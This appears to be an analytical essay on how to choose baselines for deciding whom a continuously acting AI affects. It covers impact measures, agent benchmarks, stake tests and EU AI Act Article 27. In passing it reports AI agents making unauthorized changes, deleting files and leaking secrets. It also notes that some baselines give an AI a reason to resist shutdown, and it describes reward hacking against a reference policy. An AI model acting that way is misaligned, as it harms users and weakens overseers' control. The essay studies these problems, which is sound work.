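Inaction has a different job in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They want to separate a catastrophe from an ordinary mistake. Their baseline value is how well things would go, by the designer's preferences, if nobody deployed the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below it, which is bad but hardly a catastrophe, so they add a lower mark called orthogonal value. This is how well things would go if the state of the world had no connection to what the designer wants. In the computer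 game Minecraft, where a player may have spent months building a city, it would be something like a world of randomly placed blocks. An outcome counts as catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if its value V satisfies

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

where V∅ is the baseline value and V⊥ the orthogonal value. At η = 1, the agent has wiped out everything that people's efforts had achieved or would have gone on to achieve.

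Their worked example also gives a figure for the difference between the status quo and what would have happened without the agent. On a grid where people steadily move things towards a state they like, the baseline value is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from the state people had already reached when the agent arrived, and 3.7 from the progress they would have gone on to make without it. An agent that froze everything in place would look harmless compared with the starting state, but it would deprive people of nearly half the baseline value.

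The practical problem has grown because people now let AI agents work on their files and accounts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents overwrote files, deleted them or leaked secrets. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, and some agents wiped whole drives.

*Task Success Is Not Enough*, a benchmark from October 2026, measures such damage against what the user authorized instead of against inaction. It gives agents 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of authorized changes, and any other change counts as collateral damage, apart from a little routine bookkeeping. If a user asks the agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, cancelling that meeting is fine, but cancelling the whole series is damage. An inaction baseline could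 not distinguish the two, because both differ from doing nothing.

Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs made an unauthorized change. The rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and newer models have since surpassed those tested. Much of the damage came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there were two. The agents were supposed to ask which one, but in 38.8% of these runs they made a change first. Among runs that completed the user's task, 12.8% also caused collateral damage, but this counts ambiguous tasks as completed because they have no goal to fail. Without them the rate is 4.1%, a better estimate of how often an agent does what the user wanted but also causes collateral damage.

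Authorization is a sensible baseline for an assistant, and people can check it against a written list. It also assumes that the user is the one who gets a say. In one kind of task, the user asks the agent to move a review meeting to 11 o'clock, and the attendees include partners from outside the company. The partners have a stake in the new time, but under the benchmark's rules, the agent causes collateral damage if it sends them an invitation to the rescheduled meeting, because the user did not ask for that.

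## What baseline could an AI that acts all the time use?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a future AI far more capable than people. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, as far as those wishes agree. Later writers call the people whose wishes such an AI would serve its extrapolation base. For Yudkowsky, that was all of humankind.

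Choosing the extrapolation base raises the boundary problem again, because someone has to decide who counts before the AI can serve anyone. For an AI that could remake the world, humankind is a sensible choice, and the baseline hardly matters, because almost any comparison would show a large effect on everyone alive. An AI that runs a city's buses or power supply reaches fewer people, so if it should serve the people it affects, its designers need a way to identify them. Serving people's interests differs from giving them a vote, but both require deciding whom to include.

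Who is in the base also influences what the AI does. Suppose a power-station AI serves only the city and draws so much cooling water from the river that farms downstream run dry. If the farmers had been in its base, it would have left them the water. Comparing their farms before and after would then show no effect, so they would seem to have had no claim to be in the base. Whether the farmers count as affected therefore depends on whether they were included, which is the same decision-dependence that arises with voters.

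### No day before, and no harmless way to do nothing

A council voting on a dam can compare the town with the dam to the town before the vote, or to the town if the dam is never built. Neither comparison works for an AI that sets a city's traffic lights every few seconds. Its earlier choices have already shaped the traffic before each new one, and if it stops choosing, the lights freeze, which also affects drivers.

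Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an AI driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. If the AI took over from a human driver, comparing with inaction since the start doesn't help either, because the car was already moving. An expert could instead write a safe policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, as the baseline. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can take a lot of time and is not always feasible. They call the design of a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous control an open problem.

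A different fault of treating the present moment as the status quo is that it would give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. If the AI loses reward for changes from its present state, being switched off counts as a very large change, because the AI is running now. Alexander Turner, who helped devise the stepwise inaction baseline, described this problem in a comment on Victoria Krakovna's *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020).

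### A thousand small losses

Suppose an AI plans a region's buses and revises the timetable every night. Mina lives at the end of a long route, and each revision makes the service slightly worse for her, for example by moving her bus a few minutes later or tightening her connection. She loses 0.01 points on a 10-point scale with each revision, and a person counts as affected if the difference is at least 1. After 1,000 nights, a little under three years, she has lost 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 points, the whole scale.

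If we compare each revision with leaving the timetable alone that night, the difference for Mina is a hundredth of the threshold. By that comparison, no single revision affects her, although together the revisions have taken away everything the scale measures.

Side-effect penalties for AI agents mostly avoid this problem because they have no threshold. An agent that loses reward in proportion to the size of each change loses as much for 1,000 small changes as for one change 1,000 times as large. The problem arises when we ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether Mina belongs on a list. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would put her on the list, but it would also add, every night, everyone else whose bus moved by a few minutes.

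A better remedy is to add up the differences before applying the threshold. If δ_k is the difference that revision k makes to a person's level, then n revisions affect that person when

|δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_n| ≥ t

The differences have to be added with their signs, so someone who loses 0.01 on 500 nights and gains 0.01 on the other 500 has a sum of 0, while Mina's sum is −10. Each difference compares the timetable after a revision with the one just before it, so the intermediate timetables cancel out and the sum is the difference between the latest timetable and the original. Adding up the steps is therefore equivalent to using the no-decision baseline from the first night. Someone still has to choose when to start counting, and if the count restarts every month, Mina never reaches the threshold.

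### A million customers

Suppose an AI runs a power grid. It has to match supply to demand from moment to moment, and the grid would shut down if the AI stopped sending commands. A million customers are at 8 with normal power and would be at 2 in a blackout.

One afternoon the AI has to take one of two lines out of service for repair. If it takes out line A, 200 customers in a valley get a weak supply and fall to 6, but if it takes out line B, nobody notices any difference. The AI chooses line A because the repair crew is nearer to it.

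| Comparison | Who is affected by choosing line A |
|---|---|
| Sending no command, counting gains and losses | 1,000,000 customers |
| Sending no command, counting only losses | nobody |
| Choosing line B | 200 customers |

Compared with a blackout, every routine choice benefits all million customers, even the people in the valley, so it affects all of them. If only losses count, a choice affects only the people it leaves worse off than a blackout would. Neither answer helps decide whom to consult about the repair.

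Even a harmless null action can make the list too long. Lindner and colleagues point out that many real environments are chaotic, meaning that tiny disturbances grow into large differences. A delivery robot that crosses a street may change the weather weeks later. An agent with a strong penalty for departing from inaction would then do nothing, while one with a weak penalty might cause real damage. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent can trace more of these differences.

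By the same reasoning, a family could count as affected if it rains on their wedding day because the robot took another street. Counting only the effects that someone could reasonably forecast would exclude the family today, but perhaps not once forecasts improve.

### Four tests for a baseline

These cases suggest four tests for a baseline that an AI could use while acting all the time:

- Is it always defined, even years after the AI started?
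- Does it catch effects that accumulate, like Mina's?
- Does it treat inaction as a choice that can affect people?
- Does it avoid ratifying the AI's own past changes, that is, treating them as the normal state of things?

Vika gives two examples of the last problem. In the first, an AI has to open the front door to go to the store. Once the door is open, it will stay open if the AI does nothing, so the stepwise inaction baseline gives the AI no reason to close it on the way out. In the second, an AI driver accelerates along a straight road towards a red light and a pedestrian. If the AI then does nothing, the car will keep moving at the same speed, so the baseline already includes what will happen if the AI doesn't brake.

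The table applies the tests to six candidate baselines. Designers of AI systems proposed several of them to limit damage or to make an AI safe for its user, and Arrhenius proposed the stake test for democracies. Using them to judge whom an AI affects goes beyond those proposals, as do the verdicts below.

| Baseline | Always defined? | Catches accumulated effects? | Treats inaction as a choice? | Avoids ratifying past changes? |
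|---|---|---|---|---|
| A world without the AI | in principle | yes | if someone else would have acted | yes |
| Doing nothing at each step | yes, given a null action | no | no | no |
| What people expect the AI to do | often not | only if expectations stay put | if people expect it to act | no |
| Handing control to a human | if a human can take over | if measured from the start | if the human would have acted | if measured from the start |
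| A fixed reference policy | if the policy covers the case | if run from the start | if the policy would have acted | if run from the start |
| The stake test over whole policies | once the options are settled | yes | yes | mostly |

### A world without the AI

If we compare with a world in which nobody deployed the AI, we don't need a null action. In that world, the human driver would still be driving on the highway. Engineers would still be balancing supply on the grid, so an AI that let the power go out would affect a million people.

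Nobody knows exactly how the world would go on without the AI, so Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline value by averaging over what the designer considers possible. The baseline therefore always has a value in principle, but after twenty years it would be little better than a guess. People born because of changes the AI made have no life without the AI to compare theirs with.

This baseline counts Mina as affected if the old timetable would otherwise have stayed. But it misses people who come to depend on what the AI provides. Suppose the AI doubles the buses to another village, raising Omar from 5 to 10, and he takes a job in town because he can now get there. Three years later the AI withdraws the extra buses and he is back at 5. He would have been at 5 without the AI, so by this baseline it has not affected him, even though he has lost his job.

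Software updates also make the starting date uncertain. If a company replaces its bus planner with a new model every year, and each model's baseline starts from the world as it was when that model took over, then everything earlier models changed becomes part of the baseline. Starting every baseline from when the first model took over avoids this but requires a longer forecast.

### Doing nothing at each step

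Stepwise inaction is easy to define wherever there is a null action, but it fails the other three tests. Under this baseline, Mina isn't affected, every grid repair affects a million people, and a blackout affects no one if the AI causes it by sending no command.

In the comments on the essay, a reader asked whether an impact measure should treat a bad default differently, as when the car will hit the pedestrian. Vika replied that the baseline is the default course of events, good or bad. Its purpose is to filter out effects the agent did not cause, so that the agent has no reason to interfere with them.

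That is a good reason for anyone designing a penalty. If an AI stays switched off and a stranger dies of an unrelated illness, nobody would blame the AI. The grid AI is different because people gave it a job and then stopped doing it themselves. A council that never reads its river gauges differs in the same way from a charity that has never heard of the town.

Vika suggests returning to the baseline of inaction since the start and rewarding the AI for as long as its task remains done. The AI would then have a reason to close the door behind it, but not to undo the task. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward high enough to stop the AI undoing its work might also make it ignore the damage. Some tasks have no finished state. And an AI that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. The second objection matters most for running a grid or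 a bus network, because that work never ends.

### What people expect

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has suggested comparing an agent's behaviour with what people expected of it. In Shah's driving example, if the baseline is every other driver falling unconscious at the wheel, normal driving has a huge effect on you every second, because it saves you from a pile-up. If the baseline is the other drivers never having left home, normal driving also affects you all the time, because on empty roads you could drive as fast as you liked. But if the baseline is what you expected, which is that people would drive normally, then normal driving hardly affects you, while a driver falling unconscious would affect you.

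This baseline handles the grid example better than stepwise inaction does. Customers expect the lights to stay on, so a blackout affects all of them, and the repair affects only the 200 who expected a normal supply.

Shah proposed the idea as an account of what people find impactful, not as a rule for AI systems, and accepted that there was no clear way to code it. People disagree about what to expect, one person can have conflicting expectations, and most customers have no expectations about which line the AI will repair. Expectations also adapt. By the second year, Mina expects her bus service to get a little worse, so each further cut matches her expectations. A company could also shrink its list of affected people by warning them in advance that the service would be terrible.

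We could use the expectations people had when the AI started, which would include Mina. But Omar's expectations changed for a good reason, since he had been riding the extra buses for three years. It is hard to see how a rule could count his new expectations and ignore Mina's resignation without taking a view on which expectations people are entitled to, and then it would not be a neutral benchmark.

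### Handing control to a human

Marklund and colleagues describe a related proposal that Vanessa Kosoy made in 2021. At every step the AI can either act or delegate to the human, and the baseline is how things would go if it always delegated. Kosoy's rule, the Hippocratic principle, is that an AI should not make things worse than letting the user handle them alone. In simplified form, the rule requires that

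E[max(V_user − V_AI, 0)] ≤ ε

V_user is how well things turn out, by the user's judgment, if the user handles them, and V_AI is how well they turn out if the AI does. E is the average over the possible worlds the AI considers, and ε is a very small number. Because the formula replaces negative shortfalls with 0, a large gain in one possible world cannot make up for a loss in another. The rule has to hold no matter when someone measures the result, so it would catch a decline spread over 1,000 nights if Mina were the user.

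An AI can obey the rule by delegating every time, so it always has a safe option as long as a human is able to take over. The driver of the car has to be awake, and the grid's engineers have to remember how to balance supply by hand. If the company dismissed those engineers ten years ago, handing over control today means a blackout, and the comparison gives the same useless answer as stepwise inaction. Measuring from the day the AI took over would assume the engineers who worked there then, but it would require another long forecast.

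The rule also protects only the user. The AI's user might be the manager of Mina's bus company, who would have cut her service just as far to save money. The AI then makes nothing worse for the manager, and it leaves Mina no worse off than the manager would have. The baseline could instead be what the people affected would have done with the buses, but then we need to know who is affected before we can apply it.

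### A fixed reference policy

A reference policy is a rule for behaviour that designers choose in advance and compare the AI with. It could be a safe policy written by an expert, as Lindner and colleagues suggest, or a "dumber" policy that would encode what should normally happen, which Turner mentions in a comment on the essay.

This baseline can give the right answer in both invented cases. If the reference policy keeps the original timetable, Mina has lost 10. If it repairs the line that disturbs fewer people, then choosing line A affects the 200 people in the valley. Doing nothing also counts as affecting people, because a blackout differs from what would have happened under the policy.

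But the results depend on who writes the policy. If the bus company had chosen a reference timetable with one bus a week to Mina's village, she might still have been better off after all those cuts than under the reference. Marklund and colleagues make a related point about a definition of reward hacking (scoring well on the stated reward while doing badly by the true one). The definition compares an AI with a reference policy that the designer can choose freely. Doing worse than that policy is not necessarily harmful, because the policy may be very good.

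Written policies also have gaps. A policy written for a grid of coal stations may not cover a grid with a million home batteries. Designers could instead train a model to imitate operators they trust, and the model would produce an answer in any situation.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, studied a similar arrangement, in which designers keep an AI close to a model of a trusted policy. They showed in theory that the AI can stay close to the model without staying close to the trusted policy. In unfamiliar situations, the model gives some probability to unlikely actions, and an AI trained to maximize reward will exploit them. They thought the systems of the time were too weak to show the failure precisely, but training a language model gave some evidence that it could matter in practice.

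The danger in using the reference to judge who is affected is that it is least reliable when the AI does something new, which is when people most need to know whether they are affected.

### The stake test over whole policies

The stake test normally compares the options open to a council in one vote. For an AI that acts all the time, each option can be a whole policy, followed over a stated period. Person i's stake is then

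s(i) = max v(i, π) − min v(i, π)

where π runs over the policies that the people responsible for the AI could give it. Mina's stake is 10 if those policies include keeping the old timetable and trimming it every night, and nobody has to say which of the two is normal. Sending no commands is one of the policies, so inaction is a choice like any other.

This version also largely avoids ratification. Suppose the company reviews its policies after the 1,000 cuts and can still restore the old service. Mina then has 10 at stake in the review, even though the cuts are now the default. She loses this claim only if the service can no longer be restored, for example because the company has sold the buses. A review should therefore come before any irreversible change.

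The test also separates two decisions that the inaction baseline treats as one. All million customers have a stake in how the AI runs the grid, because some possible policies would give them frequent blackouts, but only the 200 in the valley have a stake in which line it repairs that afternoon. So everyone could have a say when the company chooses or changes the policy, while customers in the valley could get a warning or a way to object to repairs. People also choose the policy on a particular date, much like the council's vote in June, even if the AI then acts every second.

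The weakness is in deciding which options count. A general-purpose AI could do almost anything with its time, so if every possible policy counts, a patient abroad has a stake in whether the bus planner works on buses or on drug design. That brings back Goodin's nearly universal electorate. Limiting the options to what the operator has the legal authority and capacity to do, as Hultin Rosenberg proposes for states, would exclude the patient. But a company could then shorten the list by writing a narrow contract, and an AI may be capable of things that nobody authorized. People have a stake in those too, even if nobody means to choose them.

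The length of the period also matters, because a difference of 0.001 a day reaches a threshold of 1 in under three years. Over a long enough period, almost any policy affects almost everyone. Reviewing the policy on fixed dates keeps the list of affected people manageable, as long as each review's forecasts extend well beyond the next review. Otherwise a company could hold monthly reviews and never find that Mina has a stake.

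### A rival that would have done the same

Suppose two companies run navigation AIs, and each sends drivers along the same quiet street to save a few minutes. The residents' welfare is 8 if the street stays quiet and 3 if one or both AIs send traffic there, because one company's drivers are enough to fill it.

| | Rival avoids the street | Rival uses the street |
|---|---|---|
| First AI avoids the street | 8 | 3 |
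| First AI uses the street | 3 | 3 |

If the rival uses the street, nothing the first AI does changes the residents' level. It is 3 whether the first AI doesn't exist, does nothing, or is replaced by a human operator or a reference policy. The residents also have no stake in its choice of policy. The same is true of the rival, so neither AI affects them by any of these baselines. Only a comparison with what the residents expected might count them as affected, and only until they got used to the traffic.

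This is the same problem as with the two towns that would both flood Ana's farm, and the same remedy works. If we apply the stake test to pairs of policies, the residents have 8 − 3 = 5 at stake in what the two companies do together. Someone, perhaps the city, would have to get the companies to decide jointly.

AI systems add an easier version of the problem. One company may run thousands of copies of the same model, and if any one copy stopped, another would take its place and do the same thing. If we judge each copy separately, none of them counts as affecting anyone. But the company chooses a single policy for all of them, so it makes sense to apply the test to that policy instead.

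### The EU AI Act's list of affected groups

*Article 27* of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires some organizations to assess an AI system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. It applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services when they deploy certain high-risk systems, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must name the categories of people and groups "likely to be affected by its use in the specific context" and the specific risks of harm to them.

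The article does not say what to compare the use of the system with. Suppose an office replaces its caseworkers with an AI that decides 10,000 benefit claims a year and approves 6,000 of them. If the AI decides 300 claims differently from how the caseworkers would have, it affects 300 people compared with the caseworkers. If the baseline is instead that nobody decides the claims and nobody gets paid, it affects the 6,000 people it approves. All 10,000 have a stake, because the AI could approve or refuse each of them.

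The choice among the three readings matters less here than it would for an electoral roll. People on the list get no vote under the article, and the office only has to name categories, so it could write "benefit claimants" on any of the readings. The choice would matter more for groups outside the office's usual records, such as people the new system discourages from applying.

The duty does not apply until 2 December 2027, the new start date that the EU set for these systems in an amending regulation signed in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation changed Article 27 only to make it easier to reuse material from data protection assessments, and did not add a comparison.

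The duty probably would not apply to the grid AI. Article 27 exempts the Act's critical infrastructure category, which, according to the AI Act Service Desk, covers safety components in the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating. The safety rules for high-risk systems still apply to these components, but their operators do not have to list the people affected.

For the systems it covers, the article's rule on updates comes closest to dealing with continuous action. The organization must update the information if it considers that any part of the assessment has changed or gone out of date. This could apply when a benefits system starts refusing a new group of people overnight, but if the system became slightly stricter every week, officials might never see a week in which the assessment needed changing.
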